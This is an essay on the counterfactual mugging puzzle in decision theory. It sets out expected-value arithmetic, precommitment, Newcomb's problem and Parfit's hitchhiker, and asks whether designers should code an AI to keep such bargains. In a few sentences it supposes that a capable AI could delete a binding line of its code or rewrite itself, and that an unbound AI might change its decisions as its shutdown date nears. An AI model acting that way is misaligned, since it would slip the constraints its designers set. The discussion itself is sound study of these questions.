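# Binding an AI in advance: can commitments written into code make an agent keep bargains it would later have reason to break?

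## What is the bargain, and what does it mean to bind an agent to it?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given its aims and beliefs. It concerns a bargain that looks good to the agent before a coin toss but bad afterwards if the coin lands the wrong way. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to ask whether an agent should commit itself in advance. The question matters in practice for AI because programmers can decide how a program will behave before it runs.

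Vladimir Nesov described the case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion site Less Wrong. Omega, a being that can predict what people will do, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent is free to refuse, and its answer affects nothing else.

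Several stipulations rule out easy ways to avoid the problem. Omega is completely honest, so the agent can trust that the coin and the prize were real. Omega can also work out what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. The two will not meet again, so the agent gains nothing from building a reputation with Omega for paying. And the agent heard nothing about the game until the coin had already landed. Nesov adds a postscript for readers who accept the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. He asks them to assume that this coin falls tails in nearly all the branches, so few other versions of the agent collect the $10,000.

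A comment under Nesov's post points to a 2007 report of a very similar case by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who had heard it from Josh von Korff, then a graduate student in physics at Berkeley. In Korff's story, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day and can choose whether to give the beggar a penny. The god gives him a gold coin if and only if he would have given the penny had he met a beggar instead. The structure matches Nesov's, but the important difference is that Nesov's agent gets only one toss, while Korff's traveller is on the road every day, so a habit of giving pays for itself over time.

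In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) first credited the coin-toss case to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, then corrected himself, noting that the book has a related puzzle with boxes and that Nesov had come up with the coin version independently. Yudkowsky's version raises the stakes to $1,000 and $1,000,000 and swaps the sides of the coin, so the agent pays on heads.

### The gamble before and after the toss

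An expected value is an average that takes chance into account. It is the sum of the amounts the agent might gain or lose, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $10 on one side of a fair coin and nothing on the other has an expected value of $5. Someone with a thousand such tickets could expect to receive an average of about $5 per ticket.

In the mugging, before the coin is tossed, an agent that would pay has a one-half chance of losing $100 and a one-half chance of gaining $10,000, so its expected gain is −$50 + $5,000 = $4,950. An agent that would refuse neither gains nor loses.

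| | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The result holds even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability *q*, whether the agent is a payer or a refuser. On heads, a payer then collects the $10,000 with probability *q*, while a refuser collects it by mistake with probability 1 − *q*. Before the toss, the payer's expected advantage is $5,000 × (2*q* − 1) − $50, which is positive when *q* exceeds 0.505. Because the prize is so much larger than the payment, a predictor only slightly better than chance is enough, so the puzzle may have practical lessons even though real predictors are imperfect.

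The game can be drawn as a tree that starts with the coin toss and splits into two branches. On the tails branch, the agent chooses either to pay and end at −$100 or to keep the money and end at $0. On the heads branch, only Omega makes a choice, and it bases that choice on its forecast of what the agent would do on the tails branch.

An act is what the agent does at one decision point, in this case handing over the $100 or keeping it. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it may meet. The mugging has only one decision point, so the agent has just two policies to choose from (leaving aside choosing at random), "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked". Although each policy specifies a single act, the policy and the act have different consequences. The act affects the outcome only if the coin lands tails, while the policy also affects it on heads, because Omega responds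 to the policy there.

Paying can also be judged from two points in the tree: ex ante, at the start, before the coin has landed, or ex post, further along, when the outcome is known. Ex ante, the policy of paying is better than the policy of refusing by $4,950. Ex post, at the tails fork, paying is worse than refusing by $100. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because the agent has learned how the coin landed, since it values money the same way in both cases.

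### Tying one's own hands

Nesov describes what an agent could do if it knew about the game in advance. It could sign a contract with a third party under which it loses $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and does not get it. If the coin then lands tails, the agent must choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so it pays Omega, and it needs no unusual principles to do so. Any penalty above $100 would work. An agent that pays Omega never owes the penalty, so it loses nothing by signing except the effort. Omega can foresee this and therefore predicts that the agent will pay. In Nesov's puzzle, however, the agent learns of the game too late to sign such a contract.

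The contract is a precommitment, a step taken in advance that removes a later option or adds a penalty for taking it. Binding is a stricter kind of precommitment, one that the agent cannot undo and that ensures it follows the chosen course. Nesov's contract does not quite bind the agent, because the agent could still refuse Omega and accept the larger loss, or persuade the third party to cancel the contract.

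Two economists brought precommitment into their theories at almost the same time, to address quite different problems. One was Thomas Schelling, whose "An Essay on Bargaining" appeared in 1956. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him as a graduate student, while he was reading reviews of a famous book on game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work. He claimed that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The standard illustration is a general who gains an advantage by giving up an option, burning the bridges behind his own army. The enemy might otherwise expect a hard enough push to send the army home, but once it knows the army can't retreat, it may decide that the push isn't worth making.

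The other economist was Strotz, whose *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) considers a person who makes a plan alone and may later abandon it. People generally value a reward less the longer they must wait for it. If each extra day of waiting shrinks the value by the same proportion (exponential discounting), a person who prefers the larger, later of two rewards today will still prefer it as the dates approach. With other patterns of discounting, the preference can reverse. Suppose someone divides the size of a reward by one plus the number of days to wait, and must choose between $50 in ten days and $80 in twelve. Today the $50 is worth about 4.5 to this person and the $80 about 6.2, so they plan to wait for the $80. On the tenth day, the $50 is worth 50 and the $80 only about 27, so they abandon the plan and take the $50.

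People paid more to limit their own temptation long before anyone had a theory of why they needed to. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, George Ainslie cites the economist Alfred Marshall, who noticed that poor households bought coal and alcohol in small amounts at retail, although a larger stock would have been cheaper. Keeping less alcohol at home made it less tempting to drink. Ainslie credits Strotz as the first theorist to trace the need for such precautions to the way people discount the future.

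Strotz took his epigraph from the story of Ulysses, which has since become the standard example of precommitment. The Sirens' song draws sailors onto the rocks. Ulysses wants to hear it and live, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax, and keep rowing whatever he shouts. He expects to want something disastrous for a while, so he arranges beforehand to be unable to act on it.

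An agent can have two reasons to bind itself, and they are easy to confuse. The first is that its tastes will change. Ulysses at the mast wants to steer for the island, and the dieter at dinner wants the cake. The second is that its incentives will change while its tastes stay the same. The general still wants to win, but he foresees that if the battle goes badly, retreat will be the sensible move, and that the enemy can foresee this too.

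Counterfactual mugging belongs with the case of the general, because the agent wants money just as much after the toss as before. Making the agent more patient or strong-willed would not help, since no temptation or weakness is involved. Even an agent with perfectly steady goals and Strotz's exponential discounting would find, once the coin landed tails, that paying gets it nothing. The mugging is also harder to resolve than the case of Ulysses. Most people side with the earlier Ulysses because the later one is under a spell, but the agent that has seen tails is under no spell and knows everything its earlier self knew, plus how the coin fell. That makes it less obvious why the earlier self should decide.

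### Two neighbouring puzzles

Newcomb's problem is the oldest of this family. The American physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous with an article in 1969 (New Statesman, 2025). A player can take both of two boxes or only the second. The first is transparent and holds $1,000. The second is opaque, and its contents depend on a forecast already made by a reliable predictor. It holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the player would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it forecast that the player would take both. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking it alone. Yet nearly everyone who takes only the opaque box gets $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both gets $1,000. Nozick found that his acquaintances split about evenly, with many on each side "thinking that the opposing half is just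 being silly". Professional philosophers are also divided; in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one.

Parfit's hitchhiker is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky's version, a traveller is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver pulls up. The driver is perfectly selfish and extremely good at reading faces, and he offers a lift to town in return for $100 from a cash machine on arrival. The traveller, who is just as selfish, would like to say yes and mean it, but once he is in town he will have no reason to hand over the money. He knows this and his face shows it, so the driver leaves him to die, though he would have rescued a traveller who was going to pay.

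In all three puzzles a predictor rewards a disposition that the agent would later like to be rid of, but the agents differ in whether they receive the reward. The hitchhiker has already been rescued when the time comes to hand over the $100, so paying looks much like settling a debt. The player who takes one box goes home with a million dollars. The mugged agent has received nothing and never will, because the $10,000 was due only if the coin landed heads. The argument that agents who pay or take one box visibly do better works well in the first two cases but is weaker in this one. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* Yudkowsky insisted that rational agents should "WIN", and Nesov closed his post by asking whether giving up the $100 is an example of winning. Among agents who have seen tails, the payers are $100 poorer than the refusers. Agents disposed to pay do better only if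 we also count those whose coin landed heads.

### What the standard theories advise after tails

Under causal decision theory, one should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation, while under evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The two theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem. Under causal decision theory, the player should take both boxes, because nothing the player does now can alter what is in the opaque one. Under evidential decision theory, the player should take only the opaque box if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, because a player who takes one box can then expect $990,000 and a player who takes both can expect only $11,000.

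Under both causal and evidential decision theory, the agent should refuse to pay once it has seen tails in the mugging. Causal decision theory rules out paying because it would cause the agent to lose $100 and bring about nothing good. Evidential decision theory also rules it out, because the agent already knows that the coin fell tails, so its chance of getting the $10,000 is zero whether or not it pays. Paying would still be excellent evidence that it is the kind of agent Omega rewards, but that evidence can't raise its chance of getting the money, and paying would leave it $100 poorer.

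Either kind of agent would have signed Nesov's contract if someone had offered it before the coin toss, though the causal agent would sign only if Omega made its forecast afterward, so that the signature could affect the forecast. If the coin has landed tails and the agent has signed nothing, it keeps its $100. The best-known view on which it should pay anyway is updateless decision theory, under which an agent keeps following the policy that looked best before it learned how the coin landed.

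## Why would a designer bind an AI to pay when paying later looks like a mistake?

An agent doesn't need updateless decision theory to pay if someone committed it to paying before the toss. One reader made this point about AI in the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*, arguing that anyone designing an AI now can commit it to paying "simply by writing code" and should do so while heads is still possible. The same reader held that an agent nobody has bound should keep its $100 once it has seen tails. Another reader objected that this didn't address the problem at all.

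The position combines advice to a designer with advice to an agent. For the designer, the argument runs as follows:

1. Before the toss, a program that will pay on tails has an expected gain of $4,950, and a program that will refuse has an expected gain of nothing.
2. Omega works out its forecast from the program, so a designer who changes the program also changes what happens on heads.
3. The designer can fix what the program does on tails by writing it into the code, and this costs far less than $4,950.
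4. The designer should therefore write a program that pays.

For the agent that nobody bound, it runs differently:

1. The coin has landed tails, so paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing.
2. The only attraction of paying was the chance of $10,000, and that chance has gone.
3. Nothing else, such as a penalty or a later round, gives the agent a reason to pay.
4. The agent should therefore keep its money.

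The claim that Omega's forecast depends on the program is easier to accept for software than for people. As someone in the same discussion observed, if an agent were made of Python routines, any being with enough computing power could read the source and work out the output. But as with Nesov's contract, a designer who follows causal decision theory gains by binding the AI only if Omega hasn't made its forecast yet. Meacham (2009) makes the same point in *Binding and Its Consequences*, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes its forecast before the player is born.

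Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that binding turns the later self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without deciding anything. On this view, a bound player may end up taking one box even though no rational player could decide to. Likewise, a bound AI that hands over $100 in the mugging does so without weighing whether to pay, so it hasn't reached a strange conclusion about the value of paying. People find this hard to imitate. The reader who proposed binding by code admitted that wanting the $10,000 could not keep a human to a promise, since that wish gives no reason to pay once the coin lands tails, and that a person would need something more durable, such as Nesov's contract. A simple program needs no motive to run its next line, but that line would not bind a more capable AI that could delete it.

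The advice to the designer holds only for gambles the designer would accept knowing the stakes. Some readers raised the stakes by having Omega ask for fifteen murders instead of the $100. One said he would carry out the murders if he trusted Omega. Another said he would never have committed himself to murder. The second answer is consistent with the argument for binding, because a designer who would turn down the gamble before the toss has no reason to build an AI that is sure to honour it.

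### The ticket that has already lost

The reader compared the two pieces of advice to advice about a lottery to show that they are compatible. Suppose each lottery ticket is worth more than it costs, and a ticket-holder offers to sell one at cost price. It is sensible to buy the ticket before the draw, but foolish to buy it once the organisers have announced the winners and it isn't among them. A person could give both pieces of advice without changing their mind about lotteries.

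The comparison is valid within limits. A wise purchase can look foolish a day later because the buyer has learned something since. The comparison supports the advice to the unbound agent, who is in much the same position as someone looking at a losing ticket.

The lottery comparison doesn't help explain why a designer should bind an AI. As a critic pointed out, the lottery has no predictor. A ticket's chance of winning doesn't depend on whether its buyer would also pay for tickets that have lost, so a policy of buying losing tickets never earns anything. In the mugging, the agent earns the $10,000 on heads because its policy is to pay after a loss. The lottery player can also pay before the draw, whereas Omega asks for money only after the agent has lost.

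Another reader offered a closer example. A prize company has been selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left, one of them the winner. The company's van calls at a man's house while he is out, and his neighbour Bob buys one of the two tickets for him. It loses, and Bob would like his $100 back. Readers were inclined to say that the man owes it, and one noted that the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Others thought the man's reason to pay came from the friendship, since he will go on living next to Bob and would like more such favours. It was also unclear whether Bob would have kept a winning ticket from a neighbour who wouldn't have repaid him for a losing one.

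If we add that condition and make Bob a stranger who reads faces perfectly and is leaving town for good, the story has the same structure as the mugging. The policy of repaying Bob is still worth having before he picks a ticket, but we probably feel much less strongly that the man owes him money.

### How much binding is worth

A designer who is certain that the AI will meet Omega, and who cares only about the average result, should be willing to spend up to $4,950 on binding it. If the chance of meeting Omega is *p*, the limit falls to $4,950 × *p*. At one in a million, that is about half a cent, less than the cost of the time needed to type the line of code.

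To be worth writing, the rule would have to be useful beyond the case of Omega, across many bargains in which others respond to what an AI is going to do. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a world with several powerful AI systems, none of them dominant, and no outside law strong enough to enforce their agreements. If such systems could commit themselves much more firmly than people can, they might avoid arms races and make trades that distrust would otherwise prevent. The same ability would also make threats more practical, so it has drawbacks for a designer as well as benefits.

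Even a designer who has calculated correctly is gambling, because there is a 50% chance that the coin lands tails and the AI pays $100 for nothing. The risk is spread out if many copies of the AI face the same bet. If a thousand people each run the same program, and Omega tosses a separate coin for each, about 500 copies will pay $100 and about 500 will collect $10,000. The total gain will be roughly $4.95 million, so the average gain per copy will be close to the $4,950 the designer expected.

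The ceiling also depends on how well Omega predicts. Call the prize *B* and the payment *c*, and let Omega be right with probability *q* about payers and refusers alike. A paying program then expects (*qB* − *c*)/2. A refusing program collects only when Omega mistakes it for a payer, so it expects (1 − *q*)*B*/2. Paying is the better policy when

*q* > (1 + *c*/*B*)/2.

For the mugging, this again gives 0.505. Only the ratio of the payment to the prize matters. If Omega offered $200 in return for the willingness to pay $100, it would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time for the agent to gain. If it offered only $100, the agent would gain nothing even if Omega predicted perfectly. The ratio is the same in a version of Newcomb's problem where the opaque box can hold a hundred times as much as the transparent one, so a reader who worked out that case also got 50.5 per cent.

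| Omega's accuracy | Paying program expects | Refusing program expects | Most worth spending on binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | $2,475 | $2,475 | $0 |
| 60% | $2,950 | $2,000 | $950 |
| 75% | $3,700 | $1,250 | $2,450 |
| 90% | $4,450 | $500 | $3,950 |
| 100% | $4,950 | $0 | $4,950 |

The assumption that Omega recognises both kinds of program equally well matters more than it seems to. Suppose it correctly recognises 99 per cent of payers but also mistakes 99 per cent of refusers for payers. Its forecasts then don't distinguish the two, and a designer would do better to build a refuser. At these stakes, building a payer is better only if a payer's chance of receiving the prize on heads exceeds a refuser's by more than one percentage point.

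Nesov's $1,000 penalty contract depends on a third party to enforce it, while code that pays automatically does not. If enforcement is uncertain, the agent will pay Omega only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of enforcement is more than $100. A $1,000 penalty is therefore enough if that chance is above 10 per cent, but a $101 penalty is enough only if enforcement is practically certain.

Either device also has to apply on the right occasions. Readers worried about a con man who claims to be Omega and says that the coin came up tails. One of them put the expected payoff at $5,000 and the expected cost at $50, and concluded that committing oneself is worthwhile if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that Omega is genuine. That threshold seems a little low, because a con man would always report tails and cost the AI $100 every time. A genuine Omega would bring in $4,950 on average,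 so at least 2 per cent of the Omegas that the AI deals with would have to be genuine for the commitment to be worthwhile. Nesov's own view was that one commits to paying only in exactly the situation he described, not to giving $100 to anyone who asks. How well an AI could follow that rule would depend on how well it could recognise the situation.

### Why the two verdicts need not conflict

The designer's $4,950 already accounts for the possible $100 loss. The designer agrees with the unbound agent that paying after tails is a plain loss, but accepts that loss for the possible gain on heads. The two don't contradict each other, because the designer is ranking policies before the toss, while the agent is ranking acts after learning the result.

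*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a follow-up to Nesov's post, examines where the probabilities of one half in the designer's calculation come from. They describe what the designer knows and can't simply be facts about the coin. One reader of the original post suggested using as a "coin" whether the 1,098,374,928th digit of pi is odd or even. The digit is already fixed and is the same in every possible world, yet it works as a fair coin for people who agree not to calculate it beforehand. If the designer calculated the digit before finishing the program and found that it meant tails, the case for binding would disappear, just as it does for the agent. If an ordinary coin landed last week but the designer hasn't heard the result, binding still makes sense, provided that Omega has yet to make its forecast.

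A good policy can require acts that look wrong one at a time, even when there is no predictor and nobody learns anything new. Meacham discusses an example from the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts the remaining half in half, and so on without end. He offers Eve the pieces faster and faster, so that he offers them all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its own size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1 unit. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. At every offer Eve does better by accepting, whatever she does about the others, because one piece can't make the difference between a finite number and an infinite one. So she accepts them all and ends up at −9. If she could have bound herself at the start to take only the first hundred pieces, she would have had nearly the whole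 apple and stayed in Eden.

Arntzenius and his colleagues concluded that Eve's reasoning is not at fault. Agents that can't bind themselves are vulnerable to exploitation in some situations, and that inability is bad luck rather than a failure of rationality. The reader thought much the same about the mugged agent, which reasons well but would have been richer, on average, if its designer had planned ahead.

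Meacham rejects this defence. An agent that can bind itself has options it would otherwise lack, so it faces a different decision problem. The fact that Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself does not excuse a theory that leads her to disaster when she can't. Meacham adds that the disaster is avoidable, because an agent could follow a rule of doing whatever it would have bound itself to do. Unlike resolute choice, that rule applies even if the agent never made a plan.

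The objection doesn't affect the advice to the designer, who has the extra option of writing the commitment into the code. It is a stronger challenge to the advice to the unbound agent. The two pieces of advice are consistent, but the second could still be wrong.

### Waiting is a policy too

Critics in the comments thought that the reader had misunderstood what a predictor does. If an agent waits to see the coin before deciding, Omega can predict that it will refuse to pay the $100 on tails, because it will see nothing to gain by paying. Omega therefore gives it nothing on heads, so the agent does no better than if it had announced in advance that it would refuse.

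This point strengthens a designer's case for binding. A program with no instruction about Omega will still do something when Omega asks for money, and Omega forecasts what it will do, so no program can keep both possibilities open. If there is no penalty for refusing and no later round, a designer who leaves the AI free to choose by the effects of its acts has chosen the policy of refusing, worth $0, over the policy of paying, worth $4,950.

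The reader accepted that predictors work this way and did not object to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where the player's choice correlates with what is in the opaque box. In the mugging, though, the forecast affects the money only on heads, and the coin has landed tails. "Who cares any more how the predictor would have acted?" the reader asked. An agent that learns it was always a refuser can infer what would have happened on heads, but paying is no more useful to it now.

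The critics replied that such an agent prefers lower expected values, which they called pathological. This is true only from the standpoint of someone who hasn't seen the coin. The objection is wrong if it means that the agent picks the worse option when it chooses.

A weaker version of the charge does succeed, because nobody who expected to meet Omega would want to build this agent. Even a designer convinced that the reader's advice to the unbound agent is right, and that refusing after tails is rational, would avoid installing that way of choosing in the AI, at least for this problem. The best account of how to choose then differs from the best program to install. One participant who worked on AI found this intolerable, and said that any agent that doesn't pay in such situations will rewrite itself into one that does. If so, an AI able to modify itself wouldn't need a human designer to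 bind it, as long as it thought to rewrite itself before it learned how the coin had landed.

The critics also asked for an exact rule about when to stick to a commitment. The reader's position supplies one that a programmer could easily write down: pay if bound, and otherwise choose the act with the best effects from now on. But an agent that follows this rule can't collect the $10,000 if Omega takes it by surprise. Schwarz regards it as uncontroversial that someone who knows Newcomb's problem is coming should commit to one box if they can. He is doubtful about binding oneself just in case the problem arises, because a different predictor might reward the opposite disposition. A designer who has never heard of Omega is in the second situation.

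### When the game is repeated

Bargains in ordinary life are rarely made only once. One commenter compared the mugging to having friends who would give us $1,000 in an emergency because they believe we would do the same for them. Another replied that the friends may one day need the money, so the return favour is a real prospect, not just a counterfactual one. The reader who wanted to bind AIs by code thought the repeated game was more useful to study, since designers want an AI that can make more than one decision. If there is another toss to come, an agent that has seen tails could still gain from it.

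That hope can vanish if the agent knows when the game will end. Suppose Omega will play three rounds and will stop early if the agent ever refuses. If the third coin lands tails, no further rounds depend on paying, so the agent refuses. Omega can foresee this and pays nothing on heads, which makes the third round worthless. In the second round, paying $100 would only get the agent into that worthless third round, so it refuses there too. The same is true in the first. An agent bound to pay would have expected $14,850 over the three rounds, and this one gets nothing. With a hundred rounds and a known end, the agent refuses in every round for the same reason and gives up an expected $495,000, so the designer has even more reason to bind it.

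Things are different if no round is known to be the last. Suppose that after every round there is a chance *d* of another, and that the offers still stop for good after one refusal. Counting from now, the expected number of further rounds is *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, which adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*). Each is worth $4,950 to an agent that goes on paying. After tails, it is therefore worth handing over $100 when

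4,950 × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 100,

which means that *d* must be at least 100/5,050, or about 0.02. At a 1 per cent chance of another round, the future is worth only $50 and the agent should refuse. At 50 per cent it is worth $4,950. A reader who said he would pay only if he saw more than a 2 per cent chance of its happening again had arrived at nearly the same figure by counting just one further round. An agent in this game pays for the same reason as Korff's traveller, and no one has to bind it.

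This result depends on Omega walking away after a refusal. Another reader doubted that it would, since Omega predicts what the agent will do and has no need to punish past refusals. An agent could then refuse today and still win tomorrow if it managed to commit itself to paying in between. The reply was that the reasoning that leads an agent to refuse today will probably lead it to refuse tomorrow too, so a refuser should expect about $0 from all the later rounds and a payer about $4,950 from each. An agent that follows evidential decision theory can treat this as a reason to pay. An agent that follows causal decision theory keeps the $100, because today's refusal is only a sign of its later choices and doesn't cause them.

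The result also depends on the agent not knowing when the rounds will end. As one critic remarked, the universe won't last forever, so eventually another round will be too unlikely to justify paying. If the agent and Omega can both identify that point in advance, the agent will refuse to pay then, and so in the round before, and so on back to the first, even if another round is almost certain for years to come. The reader answered that he wouldn't trust himself to estimate the odds so precisely. That is a fair reply for a person but less convincing for an AI whose operators have set a date for shutting it down. The reader also said that designers wouldn't want an AI to start deciding differently because its decommissioning was near. An unbound AI that pays only for the sake of later rounds would change its decisions in this way, and its designer could prevent that by writing the commitment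 into its code before the first toss.

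## Does an agent that nobody bound have a reason to pay?

Almost everyone agrees that an agent should commit itself to paying if it hears about the game in time. According to the reference entry on LessWrong, where Nesov posted the case, people disagree only about the agent that made no commitment. That agent has seen tails, expects no further rounds and runs no code written with Omega in mind. Chris Leong asked readers about this agent on 17 December, in a question listed on GreaterWrong (2019), a mirror of LessWrong: "Counterfactual Mugging: Why should you pay?"

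Leong leaned towards paying but found it hard to defend. A refuser accepts that it would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but denies that this matters now, so pointing it out doesn't help. The payer needs a reason that still holds for an agent that knows the coin landed tails.

### Doing what one would have committed to

The simplest argument for paying is that the agent would have committed to it if it had had the chance. Only bad timing prevented the commitment, and the agent's aims haven't changed since, so it should act as if it had made the commitment.

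Leong replied that the agent didn't make the commitment, and that anyone who wants it to act as though it had must explain why. He contrasted the mugging with Newcomb's problem, where a player who wishes they had committed to one box can take one box and will almost certainly find $1,000,000 in it, just as if they had committed. In the mugging, an agent that has seen tails would rather not have committed, and if it keeps its $100, it finds that it hadn't.

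A defender of paying answered that people work out decision theory in advance to guide their later choices. Someone who thinks about the mugging before facing it can consider both outcomes of the coin toss and see that paying is the better policy by $4,950 on average. It would be odd to adopt the policy for that reason and then drop it when Omega asks for the money. If we plan to go to a shop, hearing that it has closed is a good reason to stay at home, but not if we had already decided to go even if it was closed. The policy of paying likewise already allows for tails, so learning that the coin landed tails shouldn't change our minds.

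This answer works best for people who have read about counterfactual mugging. Nesov's agent hasn't, so it never had a chance to think about the policy in advance. Leong also thought the argument was circular. It tells the agent to take the heads branch into account because agents that do so earn more on average, but that average already includes the heads branch. The defender replied that ignoring heads because it didn't happen is circular too, since it assumes that only the actual branch counts, which is what the two sides dispute. Both complaints seem fair. People who think that only tails matters now won't be persuaded by the average gain of $4,950, just as the $100 loss won't persuade people who are comparing policies.

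Raising the stakes makes paying harder to accept. Leong imagined that Omega wants to cut off the agent's hand, and would have saved its life if the coin had landed the other way. Someone who values their life more than their hand might agree to this before the toss. It is much less clear that someone who never agreed should now give up their hand. The defender compared this to giving up a hand to save a person who would have done the same for us. That comparison is probably persuasive largely because a person would be saved, whereas nobody in the mugging needs the agent's hand.

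An agent might also pay because it is unsure which side is right. Suppose it gives probability *r* to the view that it should follow the best policy. If that view is correct, paying is worth $4,950, and if it is wrong, paying wastes $100. Assuming that we can compare the two amounts directly, the agent should pay when

4,950 × *r* > 100 × (1 − *r*),

which means that *r* must be above about 2 per cent. Leong thought this was good advice for anyone who really met Omega, but it doesn't help us find out which view is correct.

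Omega might instead make its forecast by simulating the agent. If the coin lands heads, Omega simulates the agent's response to tails. An agent that hears Omega's request then can't tell whether it is the real agent after tails or the simulated one after heads. If both are equally likely, and the agent cares about the real agent's money, the expected value of paying is again $4,950. This is an ordinary reason to pay, because paying may bring about the reward. The reason disappears if Omega can make its forecast without running anything that might be the agent, for example by proving what the source code will output.

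### Being the kind of agent that does well

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, assesses theories of rational choice by the expected success of the agents who follow them. He questions whether standard decision theory is right to give special weight to the time of decision. If expected success is calculated before the coin toss, paying in the mugging is clearly better than refusing.

Defenders of causal decision theory have a standard reply, which goes back to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. If a good predictor gives money to people who are going to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. Meacham thinks this reply shows only that causal decision theory is consistent. Someone who believes it is rational to take one box in Newcomb's problem will deny that the predictor rewards irrationality.

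A bigger problem for the argument from success is that the winners change from game to game. Gibbard and Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. A player who follows either causal or evidential decision theory will take both boxes after seeing what is in them, so the predictor leaves out the big prize and the player usually gets $1,000. A player who would take only one box whatever they saw usually gets $1,000,000.

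The philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised a case in which causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times, with a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor announces whether the bettor will win it. A bettor who follows evidential decision theory always backs the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet costs less. This bettor can expect to win once and lose nine times, for a total loss of $7. A bettor who follows causal decision theory ignores the announcement, backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

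Even if payers did best in every game, it might not follow that paying is rational. Parfit gave the example of a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber can't threaten him into opening his safe. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make what the man does under its influence rational. Someone who accepts this could say it is good to be an agent that pays and still deny that an agent has any reason to pay after tails.

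### Can a plan give a reason to carry it out?

We could close this gap by showing that a good plan gives an agent a reason to follow it. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) begins with a reason to doubt that it does. A commitment seems redundant if the agent will prefer the option it has committed itself to, and keeping the commitment seems irrational if it won't.

Andreou surveys attempts to show that a rational agent can be resolute, meaning willing to stick to a plan even when it believes the plan conflicts with its current preferences. Some philosophers argue that it can be rational not to reopen a question one has settled. Others say we should follow the most beneficial way of deliberating, even when it leads to a choice we don't prefer. If a rational agent can be resolute, Andreou suggests, it may not need to spend resources on precommitment. Contracts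 and penalties would then be useful mainly to people who are irrationally irresolute.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this kind of resolute choice in 1990. He contrasted it with sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what it will want later and considers only plans it expects to carry out. Suppose both kinds of agent learn about Omega before the toss, and Nesov's contract costs $50 to draw up. The sophisticated agent expects to refuse on tails, so it buys the contract and expects to gain $4,900. The resolute agent decides to pay without a contract and expects to gain $4,950. But once the coin lands tails, a critic can say the resolute agent would be $100 better off if it changed its mind.

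David Gauthier proposed a stricter test in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). An agent should carry out a plan only if it can expect to do better by continuing than it would have done had it never adopted the plan. Parfit's hitchhiker passes, because he would have died in the desert without his plan to pay. The mugged agent fails, because after tails, paying leaves it $100 down, and without the plan it would have lost nothing. So Gauthier's reason for keeping promises doesn't extend to the mugging, even for an agent that planned to pay.

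In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) asks how a decision alone could justify what someone does later. His Ulysses is walking home from the office, and his route passes a bar called the Sirens. He wants to go home but expects to prefer the bar once his friends call out to him. The social theorist Jon Elster would advise him to take another route. Verbeek calls this causal commitment, because it removes an option. He thinks Ulysses can also commit himself rationally, just by deciding.

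Verbeek explains that people have limited time to think, and that they make mistakes at the last minute. Plans protect them only if they don't reconsider each plan as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Ulysses has reason to distrust his judgment when he is outside the bar, so he should stick to his decision unless he learns something relevant to it.

An agent that had planned to pay on tails could say that seeing tails is not new in this sense, because it made the plan for that event. But it has no reason to distrust its later judgment, which is better informed than its judgment when it made the plan. Verbeek discusses a proposal by Govert den Hartogh, who compares an earlier decision to a doctor's orders. We follow the orders because the doctor knows better, and we lose that reason if we come to know better ourselves. On den Hartogh's view, the agent has little reason to obey its earlier self.

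Verbeek thinks that decisions can sometimes create stronger reasons. In his example, a mother has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to flip a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and Jane on tails, and the coin lands tails. It would now be unfair not to give Jane the treat, although the mother could just as well have assigned the sides the other way round. The philosopher John Broome objected that giving Jane the treat is fair because Peter would have received it on heads, not because the mother's decision created a reason. Verbeek answered that Peter would have received it only because of that decision.

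Either way, the example bears on the mugging because what would have happened on heads affects what the mother should do after tails, so an agent that refuses to pay can't say that such facts never matter. But the mother loses nothing by following her plan, and Jane has a claim on her, whereas the mugged agent loses $100 by paying and wrongs nobody by refusing.

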